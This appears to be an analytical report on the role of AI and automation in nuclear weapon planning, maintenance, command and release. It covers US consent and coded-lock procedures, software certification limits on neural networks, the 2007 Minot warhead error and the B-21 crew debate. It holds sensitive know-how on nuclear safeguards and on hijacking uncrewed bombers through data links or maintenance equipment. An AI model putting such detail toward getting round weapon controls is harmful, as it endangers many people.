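During flight, software can repeat the route search using the aircraft's current position, its remaining fuel and any new threats in the fused sensor picture, but the crew has fewer choices by then. Suppose a bomber flying at 900 kilometres an hour avoids a newly detected radar by a detour that adds 75 kilometres, or five minutes. If it has another 900 kilometres to fly, it must average about 980 kilometres an hour to arrive on time, which may be beyond its engines or its fuel. An enemy could also switch on a decoy radar beside a safe leg of the route so that the software steers the bomber towards real missiles.

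General Bussiere's 2025 memo on B-21 crews lists "agile replanning in combat" among the skills the mission requires. This is official evidence that the Air Force expects crews to replan in flight, but the memo does not describe the software they will use. In the 2010s, the Air Force began installing a communications upgrade called CONECT on the B-52H. According to the Air Force, it lets crews receive new mission plans and retarget weapons in flight, whereas they previously relied on data loaded before take-off. The upgrade supplies data links and displays, neither of which requires AI.

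Saalman goes further and finds "indications" that the B-52H uses AI in several ways, including to analyse data for mission planning. She thinks the B-2 probably does too because it needs similar capabilities. Some of her examples are poor evidence of AI, such as a transportable communications unit that combines a 5G network with a satellite gateway, and the "Quad Crew" programme, whose name suggests a crew of four instead of today's five. Her inference about the B-2 does not show that either bomber's crew uses AI to replan a nuclear route.

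US doctrine leaves nuclear retargeting to the national leadership and gives subordinate commanders very little room to adjust. This implies that nobody on board may choose a new nuclear target, although the doctrine states this limit for commanders, not crews. A new target would have to reach the crew in an order they could authenticate. CONECT's rapid retargeting is useful with conventional weapons, but on a nuclear mission it would need a barrier against use without such an order.

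Routes probably allow more discretion. If a crew needed permission for every turn around a thunderstorm, it could not make one when its radio failed or an enemy jammed it. Most likely, planners approve the route beforehand and the crew may leave it within limits on area, timing and fuel, but needs the command's approval for larger changes. This is an inference from what the mission requires, and the actual limits are probably secret.

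### Planning in other nuclear-armed states

Russia is a rare case in which the people who plan routes for weapons launched by dual-capable bombers have been publicly identified. In October 2022 investigative journalists identified military engineers at the General Staff's Main Computation Centre who program the flight paths of cruise missiles fired at Ukraine. Russian bombers can also carry a nuclear missile closely related to one of these cruise missiles, so similar specialists may plan its routes too. The journalists' evidence, however, concerned conventional strikes.

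France practises nuclear raids several times a year in an exercise called Poker, in which Rafales refuel in flight and get past simulated air defences. French planners must therefore solve the same problems of routes, tankers and timing, but the exercise gives little indication of how much of this work software does. Britain's nuclear missiles are all on submarines, so its planners don't have to route nuclear-armed aircraft through air defences. The missiles have had no assigned targets since 1994, so someone would have to set one before a launch.

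Saalman cites a report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, which concludes that China's nuclear orders would most likely go directly from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint campaign command. The conclusion suggests tight central control of missile targets, but it is an analyst's inference about the Rocket Force and may not apply to the H-6N bomber. Saalman also thinks AI on India's new naval Rafales will probably give tactical advice, but concedes that its exact nature is unclear.

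### Predicting failures before take-off

An aircraft with a broken pump cannot fly even the best route. Predictive maintenance, which aims to replace parts shortly before they fail, is the best-documented use of AI on nuclear-capable aircraft, at least as far as adoption is concerned. Engineers collect sensor readings, such as temperatures and vibrations, together with repair records. They train a model to find patterns that preceded past failures, and it then estimates the chance that each part will fail within, say, the next 20 flights. Maintenance staff can replace a part early when

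chance of failure × days lost to a surprise failure > days lost to a planned replacement

If an unexpected failure grounds a jet for ten days and a planned replacement takes one day, replacing the part early reduces expected downtime once the chance of failure exceeds 10%. Rare faults are as hard for a model that predicts failures as rare submarines are for a sonar classifier.

The F-35 programme office has chosen a platform from the company C3 AI for this purpose. Saalman reports that the two have set up a joint centre with a training curriculum for more than 1,000 developers and data scientists. Her source is C3 AI's website, so these details are the company's own claims, and they don't include a measured gain in readiness. According to US Air Force figures, the share of F-35As able to fly at least one of their missions fell from roughly two-thirds in fiscal year 2021 to about half in 2024.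 This doesn't prove that the software failed, because correctly predicting that a part will fail is of little use if no spare is available.

Saalman lists drones from Skydio and Near Earth Autonomy that collect data on the B-52's surface. The claim that they make inspections safer and quicker is plausible, because a drone can photograph the top of the fuselage and the tall tail without a person climbing up there. Either a person or a trained model could then check the photographs for cracks. Saalman gives no figure for hours saved or for extra bombers available.

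The benefit of predictive maintenance is hard to measure because a mechanic who removes a pump early can't know whether it would have failed. One solution is to test the removed parts on a bench. Another is to run the model on some aircraft without telling the mechanics its predictions, then count how many of the predicted failures happen.

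## What people must do between the order and the release of a weapon

Planning and maintenance software is used mostly before anyone orders an attack. After the order, US rules require deliberate acts by authorised people before a nuclear weapon can leave its submarine or aircraft. Computers still carry messages, hold the vehicle steady and pass signals to the weapon, but they may not start the release process themselves.

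### How an order reaches a crew

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Advisers normally take part in the discussion, but none can veto the order. The president gives an identifying code, and officers at a command centre send the decision to the forces as a short coded text called an Emergency Action Message. Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that no known system lets a leader fire missiles directly by pushing a button. People pass the order down a chain of command, and their job is to deliver genuine orders and stop any launch without one.

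The same chain that transmits an order to attack must also transmit any decision to call it off. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists the official functions of nuclear command, one of which covers both executing and terminating an attack. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, adds that leaders might have only minutes to decide if warned of incoming missiles, but days or weeks in other crises.

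Trevithick reports that Major General Neuman would like AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. This is one of the easier jobs to make safe, because a program that only picks a route cannot forge an order or alter one unnoticed if the sender encrypts the order and the crew authenticates it. The program could still pick a path that an enemy has cut, delaying the message. A late attack order would be a military failure, but a late cancellation could let a crew release a weapon after the president had tried to stop it. Sending each message over several paths at once makes a bad choice less harmful.

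### The two-person rule, the coded lock and consent

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to an American nuclear weapon or to some of its components and codes. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule guards against mistakes and against one disturbed, bribed or coerced person. It is much less effective when both people share a false belief.

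A permissive action link is a coded lock on the weapon itself. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, partly because allied troops had close access to many of the weapons. The weapon's prearming circuits, which prepare it for use, will not work until someone enters the right code, according to the Department of Defense's 1996 surety manual, since replaced. The code comes from higher command, so a crew or a thief who has the weapon still needs the code to use it.

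If a hypothetical lock has a six-digit code and allows five attempts, a thief who guesses has five chances in a million of opening it. The 1996 manual describes such locks as a way to "delay" unauthorised use. A thief with enough time could try to get round the lock, but the delay gives guards time to recover the weapon. Other features can disable critical parts of the warhead if someone tampers with it. A correct code shows that someone with access to the codes released it, but not that the order was wise or the target correct.

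The crew's own part is to give consent. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) separates authorisation, prearming, release and arming. Authorisation opens the coded lock. Prearming is a reversible first step that needs the crew's consent. Release needs one command to unlock the rack that holds the weapon and another to let the weapon go. Arming, which makes the weapon able to explode, happens only after the weapon senses that it has left the aircraft.

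The prearm command is a coded pattern because a plain voltage could come from lightning or a damaged wire. If the pattern has 20 events, each with two possible forms, a random pattern has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of matching it, or about one in a million. The aircraft must not store the information for the pattern in advance and must erase it after sending. Before an authorised attack begins, the design must also withstand any two independent human errors or unauthorised acts.

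### An American missile submarine

The US Navy has made public only an outline of its launch procedure. A message reaches the submerged boat by radio. Two crew members decode it and compare results, and officers check it against authentication material kept on board under two-person control. Machines receive and decrypt the signal, but people decide whether it is genuine. At this stage the command can still call off the attack by sending another message.

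The captain and the executive officer, who is second in command, must then agree that the order is authentic and complete. The president decides whether to attack. The warheads on Trident missiles are not known to have permissive action links. Instead, the Pentagon's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review called for coded control devices aboard the submarines by 1997. Such a device requires information from outside the submarine, so the crew can't launch on its own.

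Next the crew brings the boat to launch depth and holds it there, which automatic depth control makes easier. A fire-control computer gives each missile its target data while technicians watch for faults. The captain uses a key to give permission to fire, and the weapons officer pulls a trigger, so neither can launch alone. Gas pressure then pushes the missile out of its tube, and its engine ignites above the water.

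Nobody can recall a missile after it launches. The missiles leave one at a time, so a cancellation could still stop the remaining ones if the submarine receives it during the launch. None of the public accounts describes a role for machine learning in this sequence.

### A two-person bomber

The B-2 stealth bomber has a pilot and a mission commander. Unlike a missile, it can set off before the president has decided to attack. Commanders can send bombers into the air to save them from an incoming strike, but the crews need a separate order to go on to their targets. If no order comes, they must turn back without attacking, which is the safe response if the radio link has failed.

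When an attack order arrives, both crew members check it, and the code from the command unlocks the bombs. Both must then give consent. On aircraft with more than one crew member, the Department of the Air Force requires separate consent controls, far enough apart that each person has to act independently. A second crew member would add little protection if one control could give consent for both.

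A mechanical lock also holds the bomb in its rack. It must hold even if the release mechanism pushes with its maximum force, and it must return to the locked position if the crew withdraws consent or the lock loses power. Unlocking it takes two separate human actions. While the rack is locked, the chance of an accidental release must stay below one in a million per weapon station over the system's life. The limit rises to one in 1,000 each time a crew unlocks the rack, so a crew has good reason to unlock late.

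The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) allows software to send the final release signal if people have already given all the required consent. This is reasonable because a computer can time the release more accurately than a person can. It also means that a human in the loop may have approved the release some time before it happened. On an aircraft that can drop several bombs, the crew must confirm its intent for each target.

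Withdrawing consent is deliberately easier than giving it. A single human action is enough to withdraw it, and the software must then send the command to make the weapon safe before any other message. The crew or command can call off the mission until the bomb leaves the aircraft. They can also call off a B-52 mission with nuclear cruise missiles until the missiles are released, but the missiles can then fly for around three hours, and there is no public evidence that anyone could recall them.

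### One pilot and one bomb

The F-35A has only one seat, so there is no second crew member to check the order or add consent. According to NATO's public account, a nuclear mission from a European base requires explicit political approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the US president. Until then, American personnel keep the B61-12 bombs in guarded vaults. The two-person rule applies to the teams that guard, move and load the weapon.

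Before an aircraft releases a nuclear weapon, its software must receive "two distinct human affirmations" that the operator cannot make by accident. The Department of the Air Force does not require them to come from two people. Entering the code for the permissive action link can count as one of them, but only after the mission has started. If ground staff enter the code before take-off, the pilot's two acts must be prearming and release. No official document shows which arrangement the F-35A uses, so its exact sequence can only be inferred.

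The second person is therefore outside the aircraft, among the officers who send the order and the code or the crew that loads the bomb. This is weaker than a second consent switch in one respect, because once the lock is open and the aircraft is in the air, nobody else is on board to object if the pilot makes a mistake.

The B61-12's guidance can make up for part of this. The Department of the Air Force requires that a guided nuclear bomb be unable to arm after release until it receives a signal confirming that it can reach its authorised target. The bomb's guidance unit must withhold the signal if the bomb cannot explode within the set boundaries. This helps stop a badly aimed bomb from arming, but offers no protection if someone entered the wrong target.

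The rules also cover an aircraft built for several people but flown in combat by one. Before take-off, ground staff may set it to accept one person's consent, but nobody may make that change in flight. Without this restriction, one crew member could bypass the other's consent during a mission.

Commanders can recall an F-35A until it releases its weapon, as long as the pilot can hear the order. Jamming is a bigger problem on the F-35A than on a bomber because one person has to fly, listen, authenticate orders and watch for threats. The Air Force's plan to keep a crew on nuclear missions does not settle whether that crew should be one person or two.

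### British and French submarines

Only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. In its 2006 white paper on the deterrent, the government stated that the order would be sent using British codes and equipment. Two people handle and check the order at each stage. Aboard the submarine, the captain and the weapon engineer officer have separate roles in the launch.

Britain, unlike the United States, does not use a lock that only an outside code can open. In 2007, the government disclosed that British weapons had no permissive action links and that a captain with the crew's support could launch without a code from ashore. To prevent an unauthorised launch, Britain relies on training, selection and the number of people whose help the captain would need. This is less safe against a rogue crew than the American arrangement, but it still works if an attack has killed everyone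 who held the codes.

Letters of last resort deal with that second case. A new Prime Minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine, and the crews lock them in a safe. A captain would open the letter only after concluding that an attack had destroyed the British government. When the Prime Minister leaves office, the crews destroy the letters unopened. Their contents are secret, but former officials and historians say the likely choices are to retaliate, hold back, leave the decision to the captain, or place the boat under an ally's command.

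The Prime Minister writes the letters of last resort without knowing who will attack or why, and the submarine's captain has to judge from a lack of signals whether the government still exists. The historian Peter Hennessy reported that one sign is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Software could monitor radio stations for longer than an officer could without tiring, but a missing broadcast might also mean a broken antenna or a transmitter fault. Letting software conclude that the government is gone would make a communications failure much more dangerous.

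Under France's defence code, the president gives the order and the chief of the defence staff is responsible for carrying it out. A separate system called government control, to which a specialised gendarmerie unit contributes, checks that the weapons stay intact and that the forces use them only as the president has ordered. By public accounts, the captain and second-in-command of a French missile submarine must each validate an order and must act together to launch. France has no publicly known equivalent of the British letters, though its constitution names the president of the Senate as acting head of state if the presidency falls vacant.

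### Russia and China

Under Russia's published nuclear policy, revised in November 2024, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. The General Staff passes the order to the forces. Analysts believe submarine crews need codes from the General Staff before they can launch, but Russia has not published a procedure that would confirm this.

Russia also has Perimeter, a Soviet-built system for retaliating after an attack has killed the leadership. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty. Former Soviet officers have described sensors that detect nuclear explosions and lost communications, and a small bunker crew that makes the final decision to send the launch orders. If their accounts still hold, Perimeter is an automated system with a human in the loop. The crew would have the same difficulty interpreting silence as a British submarine captain,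 but probably much less time.

China's nuclear forces are under the Central Military Commission, according to its defence white papers. For decades China reportedly stored most warheads apart from their missiles. This is a strong safeguard on land, but it is impossible for a submarine that must be ready to fire at sea. China has not said whether its submarines carry warheads on peacetime patrols or what coded locks they use. On Chinese warships, a political commissar shares command with the captain. The commissar might act as the second person in a launch, but this is an inference from the general command structure.

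### How American rules treat software

The Department of the Air Force uses the term Critical Signal for any action or message that moves a weapon towards use or back to safety. Each signal towards use has to begin with an authorised person's deliberate act. Designers should avoid a system that prearms a weapon unless the operator intervenes, so a human on the loop is not enough.

Engineers must trace each signal from the person's action to the weapon and identify every component on the way that could change it. They treat software's failure to pass on a command to prearm as a reliability problem, because the weapon doesn't work, and its failure to pass on a withdrawal of consent as a safety problem, because the weapon may stay ready against the crew's will.

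Software that can start or alter a Critical Signal needs the most demanding review, a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. A team from outside the developer's organisation looks for mistakes and sabotage, and keeps its test methods secret from the programmers. Former members of this team must wait at least three years before joining the development team. Finally, the reviewers rebuild the program from its source code and compare it bit by bit with the version the developer delivered. Software that only carries target data or supplies navigation information usually gets a similar independent review without the search for sabotage.

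Under the Department of Defense's 1996 manual, independent analysts made a recommendation, and the armed service then certified the equipment or sent it back for more work. Separate analysts studied how someone might cause an unauthorised launch, and had to update that study as engineers modified the system. Each weapon system also needed a full safety review at least every five years, and extra reviews when its design or procedures changed. That edition has been superseded, but the Air Force's newer manuals follow the same approach.

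A programme office that cannot meet an Air Force requirement may ask for a deviation, and existing aircraft need not be rebuilt just because a standard has become stricter. The Air Force rules do not govern Navy submarines. Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) announced a new edition of the software manual for later that year, but the text amended in August 2022 still appears to be the latest public one.

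Mission planning leaves the most room for AI. The Department of the Air Force exempts aircraft mission-planning software from nuclear safety certification, on the grounds that the operator shows human intent by entering the target data. Planning software built with machine learning could therefore propose a route or an aim point without that certification. If an officer copied a wrong coordinate from its output, the certified software would treat the error as human intent and pass it to the weapon.

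### Whether a learned component could pass

A trained network could meet some of the rules quite easily. The manual forbids software from modifying itself, and the network would comply if engineers froze its weights after training. It would also always give the same answer to the same input if they chose the hardware and arithmetic carefully. Its calculations could be written in C, one of the approved programming languages.

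The requirement for source code that reviewers can understand and easily audit is much harder to meet. It covers code that another program generated. It presumably also covers a neural network's weights, because the Department's definition of software includes data files and external parameters. Lin notes that people generally cannot work out an advanced model's rules from its weights. A reviewer might read every line of the program that multiplies the weights and still not know when the network would give a dangerous answer.

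Standard software tests don't solve this. One recommended test checks that every statement in a program has run at least once, which exposes unused or hidden code. A neural network runs nearly all its statements on every input, so it could pass after a single example, with almost no evidence of how it would handle the next one.

Testing alone also cannot show that a system meets the numerical limits. The chance of an accidental prearm command must be below one in a million per aircraft over its lifetime. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million simulated lifetimes without a failure, or 24 billion flying hours at 8,000 hours per lifetime. Engineers instead meet such limits with physical barriers and coded signals whose chances of failure they can calculate. No comparable calculation exists for a large neural network facing an unfamiliar input.

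The prospects therefore depend on the job:

| Step | What a learned component might do | Prospect under the Air Force's public rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the order | Pick a route for an encrypted message | Plausible if it cannot read or alter the message |
| Authenticating the order | Judge whether a code is genuine | Poor: an exact comparison is simpler, and software may not guess at damaged codes |
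| Flying to the release point | Steer the aircraft | Possible if it stays separate from the weapon's circuits |
| Supplying the weapon's position | Combine navigation sources | Very hard: this software would most likely need the strictest review |
| Prearming and consent | Act for the crew | Ruled out: a person has to act |
| Timing the release | Calculate the moment after consent | Conventional software is allowed, but a network would be hard to audit |
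| Stopping an attack | Warn the crew or withhold release | The best prospect, though false alarms have a cost |

The existing rules give some support to the last row. Navigation information that can only prevent a launch or release may avoid the independent review that other navigation information needs. A learned monitor might likewise check for signs of a fault and be able only to block a launch or release. But if it wrongly blocked one valid release in 100, commanders would probably reject it as too unreliable. A false alarm would do less harm if the monitor only warned the crew, provided someone had time to investigate the warning.

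### Certification and frequent updates

Many software companies practise continuous delivery, releasing small changes as soon as they pass automated tests. The Department of the Air Force bans this for nuclear-critical software because new versions would reach crews before independent reviewers had examined them. Components that are safe separately may interact badly, so a programme office also cannot certify them one at a time, and crews may use only the complete version that passed.

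Other software on the same aircraft can change more often if designers keep it separate from the nuclear-critical software. Separate processors or protected areas of memory must prevent it from altering the nuclear-critical software. The nuclear-critical software may send data to the rest of the aircraft, but may not receive any from software that gets continuous updates. Every update must pass automatic tests of the boundary between the two. After enough small changes, the safety office can demand a new full review even if nobody has changed the nuclear-critical code.

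Lockheed Martin's Overwatch model, which engineers retrained within minutes to identify new radars, might fit this arrangement if it only informed the pilot, but would not if it helped calculate a position that the aircraft passed to a B61-12. The time and work needed for certification are a strong reason to keep the boundary firm. The F-35 programme office said that certifying the F-35A for the bomb had taken more than ten years and involved 16 government and industry organisations.

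Even with the certified part kept separate, the pilot looks at displays fed by uncertified software, and what they show may influence whether the pilot continues, turns back or gives consent. The certified part proves that a person acted, but nobody certifies that the person understood the situation correctly.

### Six warheads that nobody noticed

Human checks can fail too. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with 12 cruise missiles that the Air Force was retiring. All 12 were supposed to carry dummy warheads, but the six on one of the bomber's two pylons still had live nuclear warheads. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day. It was on the ground there for hours before ground staff noticed the mistake. For about 36 hours, nobody had known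 that the warheads were missing from storage.

The Air Force's investigation found that people had skipped or cut short checks at several stages. The crew in the storage area took out the wrong pylon after a change of plan, and the teams that moved and loaded it did not properly verify the warheads. The bomber's radar navigator inspected only the pylon carrying dummy warheads. The two-person rule gave no protection because people apply it only to weapons they know to be nuclear.

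Agreement among people is weak evidence when they all rely on the same mistaken schedule, just as it is among sensors with a common fault. If each of five checks missed a live warhead once in 100 times, and their errors were independent, all five would miss it once in ten billion times. If instead everyone started with the same false belief that the missiles were harmless once in 10,000 movements, and each check then failed half the time, all five would fail together once in about 320,000 movements, roughly 30,000 times as often.

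The Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. The crew had no order, no code and no reason to prearm anything, and the safety devices inside the warheads worked whether or not anyone knew they were there. Better automation could have helped earlier. A scanner at the storage exit, which would not need machine learning, could compare each warhead's serial number with a list of live ones and keep the gate shut if it found a match. It would still depend on an accurate list and on staff not making a habit of overriding it.

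## The plan to keep nuclear missions crewed

American release procedures rely on people on board a bomber to receive the order, check it and give consent. The US Air Force wanted its next bomber, the B-21 Raider, to be able to fly with or without a crew, but its leaders have said for more than a decade that they would want a crew on a nuclear mission. The officials who stated this intention did not cite a law or directive requiring one.

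### A bomber designed to fly with or without a crew

When Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced the new bomber in January 2011, he said it "will have the option of being remotely piloted", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A Carnegie Endowment newsletter carried a report on a Pentagon acquisition document with preliminary plans for a fleet of nuclear bombers that could fly long missions with or without pilots on board.

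Most of the bomber's detailed requirements are secret. The Defense Department's Inspector General audited the programme in September 2015, and TWZ later obtained a heavily redacted copy of the report. One of the few legible requirements is "Capable of manned and unmanned operations". A memo from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, attached to the audit, directs the Air Force to develop a bomber that can do both. This is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for an optionally crewed aircraft.

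There is much less evidence that the B-21 can fly without a crew yet. In September 2016 Randall Walden, then director of the Air Force's Rapid Capabilities Office, called uncrewed flight a basic requirement but left open when the service would add it, according to *Air Force Wants to Keep Man in the Loop with B-21 Raider* (2016). Shortly before the Air Force unveiled the bomber in 2022, an unnamed source with direct knowledge of the programme told TWZ and other reporters that developers were still keeping the option open. Nobody has publicly reported an uncrewed B-21 flight.

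"Optionally crewed" can also mean several things. A pilot on the ground might steer the aircraft over a satellite link, or the aircraft might follow a programmed route and handle surprises by itself. Gates's phrase "remotely piloted" suggests a pilot on the ground, but that pilot would need a steady stream of sensor data, and constant transmissions make a stealth bomber easier to find. An uncrewed B-21 deep inside enemy airspace would therefore probably have to rely mostly on its own software.

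### What the Air Force has said about nuclear missions

Around 2010, Lieutenant General Dave Deptula, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, dismissed the idea of a pilotless nuclear bomber. "We could do it, [but] why would you?" he asked, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. *The Obama Bomber*, an editorial in the same magazine, argued that nuclear surety, the US rules and checks meant to keep nuclear weapons safe and under authorised control, would make such an aircraft virtually impossible to deploy. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, so the editorial is informed opinion, not policy.

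In a 2013 plan for remotely piloted aircraft, the Air Force wrote that nuclear strike "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that even with safeguards it might not consider uncrewed aircraft for that mission (quoted in Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019). The word "may" makes this a forecast, and a later plan could replace it.

The best-known statement came from General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bomber force. "If you had to pin me down, I like the man in the loop", he said of the B-21, then added "the woman in the loop" and mentioned nuclear missions in particular. He was speaking on 19 September 2016 at the annual conference of the Air Force Association, a private organisation. The Air Force's own report of the event, Carr's *B-21*, confirms the setting. Rand was expressing a preference.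 In the same session he said that the Air Force was planning on a crew, although its leaders had asked for the uncrewed option (*Former B-2 Pilot to Air Force*, 2016).

Rand used "in the loop" to mean "in the cockpit", but a human in the loop can be anywhere. If an officer at a desk in Nebraska must approve an aircraft's attack, that officer is in the loop even if the cockpit is empty. A government could therefore keep a promise of human control over nuclear weapons and still put them on uncrewed aircraft.

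The public versions of the Air Force's nuclear design rules favour a crew but don't explicitly require one. Engineers must trace the full path from a person's consent to the weapon. On a B-2, that path runs through wiring and computers inside one aircraft. On an uncrewed bomber, it would also run through a ground station, a satellite and a radio receiver, all of which an enemy can attack. Certifying that path would be very hard, so the Air Force is more likely to keep to its intention than Rand's casual wording suggests. The Air Force could also have a secret directive on the subject.

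### One pilot or two

The recent argument over the B-21's crew was about who should fill its two seats. In a memo of 15 August 2025 to the Air Force's leaders and the head of STRATCOM, General Thomas Bussiere proposed one pilot and one weapon systems officer, a specialist in sensors, weapons and electronic warfare. Bussiere wrote as if the matter were settled, but the Air Force told TWZ that the memo was "pre-decisional". The weapon systems officer would probably have trained to fly the bomber in an emergency, as those on the F-15E do.

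General Stephen Davis, Bussiere's successor, said in January 2026 that the Air Force had held the same debate over the B-2. It chose two pilots partly because the aircraft was so expensive and the fleet so small. At first, B-2 pilots also needed experience as a navigator or weapon systems officer. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot*, notes that this closely resembles the solution the Air Force has now adopted.

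On 9 July 2026 the Air Force announced that the B-21 would have two pilots. The U.S. Air Force's *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement* explains that two pilots best suit the aircraft's "mission profile". The service released no further criteria, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). It will also send selected weapon systems officers and combat systems officers to pilot training to keep their experience in the bomber force.

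The announcement does not mention nuclear missions, and there is good reason not to read it as a nuclear rule, because the choice between a second pilot and a weapon systems officer made little difference to nuclear control. Either option would have put two people on board to authenticate an order and give separate consent. On the B-2, the second pilot serves as mission commander and already handles the weapons and countermeasures. The decision also does not rule out uncrewed conventional flights later, and Trevithick thinks it is unclear whether the Air Force might return to the single-pilot idea.

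Long flights are a more likely reason. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Confirms Two-Pilot Crew For B-21 Raider* (2026) cites the B-2s that flew for about 37 hours to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. If both pilots must be at the controls for nine of those hours, for take-off, refuelling, the attack and landing, they can split the other 28 and each rest for 14. With only one fully qualified pilot on board, that pilot can rest only while a less experienced colleague or the autopilot flies. This explanation is the journalist's inference, but it fits the little the Air Force has said about the mission profile.

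### Whether a crew makes recall safer

Alexander Velez-Green argued for keeping crews in a 2016 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The nuclear mission must stay manned*. He developed the argument three years later with Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. They argue that a crew can obey a recall, notice what software misses, and prevent an enemy from taking over the aircraft through a data link.

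Recall matters because a government can send a bomber out before deciding to attack. But a recall message could also reach an uncrewed aircraft, and designers could program it to fly home if it lost contact. Crews waiting for an attack order already follow much the same rule. Under this rule, a broken radio could never cause an attack, but an enemy could force the aircraft back by jamming its communications.

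A crew's advantage is clearer after the order arrives. Once two people with consent controls receive one short, authentic message, they can finish the mission without further contact, while still listening for a cancellation. On an uncrewed bomber, someone would have to consent from the ground. If that person consented before take-off, the bomber would become something like a slow cruise missile that might still accept a recall. If the person waited until the bomber was near its target, the signal would have to get through where enemy jamming was likely to be worst. Leaving consent to software would break the Air Force's rule that consent must begin with a person's act.

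Horowitz and colleagues go further, arguing that leaders who send a nuclear-armed uncrewed aircraft on patrol have in effect delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to its radio links and onboard automation. Their warning fits an aircraft that stores the code to unlock its bomb, a design a government might choose if it feared losing its communications. It overstates the danger if the bomb has a coded lock and the aircraft does not hold the code, because the aircraft could then stray across a border or crash but could not arm its weapon.

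Losing the weapon is a more realistic danger. In December 2011 an American RQ-170, a stealthy uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft, came down in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained sensitive technology. The crisis would have been far more serious if the aircraft had carried a nuclear bomb, even one that nobody could set off. Crewed bombers have also lost nuclear weapons, as at Palomares and Thule, so a crew reduces this risk but does not remove it. A surviving crew can at least choose where to ditch a failing aircraft and report where it went down.

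### What a crew might notice

In February 2007 a software fault struck a group of F-22s as they crossed the International Date Line. Eight of them lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications, according to Horowitz and colleagues. The pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii in good weather. Redundant computers could not have helped, because every jet had the same fault. An uncrewed aircraft would have needed a programmed response to losing navigation and communications at once, and the engineers who overlooked the date line might well have failed to provide one.

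Military pilots often make this argument from their own experience. Melvin Deale, who flew a B-2 in the first raids on Afghanistan in 2001, told an audience in Washington that bombers need a crew for "Sully moments", Breaking Defense reported. He meant Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing both engines. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Is technology replacing pilots?*, Colonel Geoffrey Steeves, a former B-2 squadron commander, says technology is very good at showing what is happening in an emergency, but the pilot must judge how serious it is. Another pilot, Knerl, recalls times when the computer would have brought the aircraft to its target a minute late, and thinks stepping in usually produced a better result.

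Such accounts deserve some weight because the people giving them know the work. But these people also have a professional interest in keeping pilots in cockpits, and successful interventions are easier to remember than harmful ones. A fair test would count both kinds of intervention and include accidents such as the 2008 B-2 crash on Guam, in which the pilots had only seconds to react and could not save the aircraft.

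The argument often leaves out a limit on a crew's ability to catch errors. Stanislav Petrov, the most famous person to doubt a nuclear computer, was on the ground. In September 1983 he was a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre when the system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that five American missiles were on their way. Petrov put the odds that the alert was real at about even and correctly reported a malfunction.

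Unlike Petrov, a bomber crew would receive only the order that followed from such a warning, and it would be trained to carry out an authentic order. The crew can notice a navigation fault, a garbled message or a weapon that is not responding properly, but it has little chance of noticing that the president acted on a false alarm. The second premise therefore supports having people on board to check the aircraft and the message, but those people give little protection against a bad decision made elsewhere.

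### Hijacking by data link

An attacker could try to hack an uncrewed aircraft through the radio link that carries its commands. Encryption makes commands very difficult to forge, but it does not protect against a flaw in the receiver's software or a stolen key. Horowitz and colleagues add that disconnecting the link would not remove the danger, since someone could plant malicious code through the equipment that ground crews use for maintenance. Disconnecting the link would also make it impossible to recall the aircraft.

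One argument for keeping a crew is that people on board can physically disable a compromised system. But this works only if designers give the crew a switch that the software cannot override. In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it, and cut its transmission on a motorway. His controls went through the same computers that the researchers had entered. A fly-by-wire bomber has no mechanical link to fall back on, so its protection comes from separate, well-guarded computers and a way to isolate them, with the crew as an additional safeguard.

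In the worst case, a third party could take over one country's uncrewed bomber and use it against another, starting a war between them. Horowitz and colleagues call this catalytic escalation and consider it less likely than other failures. If the bomb's lock still required a code from the national command, the attacker would also need that code. But a country whose airspace was entered by a nuclear-capable bomber would not know that the attacker lacked the code, and might respond before finding out.

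Crews can also take an aircraft where it should not go. In 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, flew his MiG-25 interceptor to Japan and defected. Horowitz and colleagues write that a regime worried about a coup might automate its nuclear weapons, because a few trusted people could then control the whole force. The claim that a crew makes hijacking harder is therefore true of outsiders but less certain of insiders, and it depends on how far a government trusts its own forces.

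### Missiles already fly without a crew

One objection to requiring crews is that most nuclear weapons already travel without anyone on board. Once a ballistic missile leaves its silo or submarine, automation steers it, and nobody can call it back. If that is acceptable, it may seem odd to object to an uncrewed bomber, which could at least turn back.

Horowitz and colleagues answer by distinguishing a launch platform from a delivery vehicle. The platform, such as a submarine or a bomber, carries the weapon, can wait, and normally comes home. The delivery vehicle, such as a missile or a bomb, makes a single trip from the platform to the target. A person decides to use the weapon before the delivery vehicle leaves, so a crew would have nothing further to decide on the way. The platform may be out for days before anyone makes that decision.

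This answer works, but it narrows the case for crews. People have to control the weapon until someone with authority decides to use it, and control after that is desirable but often impossible. A practical test for any new system is therefore whether the weapon is sent out without a crew before or after that decision.

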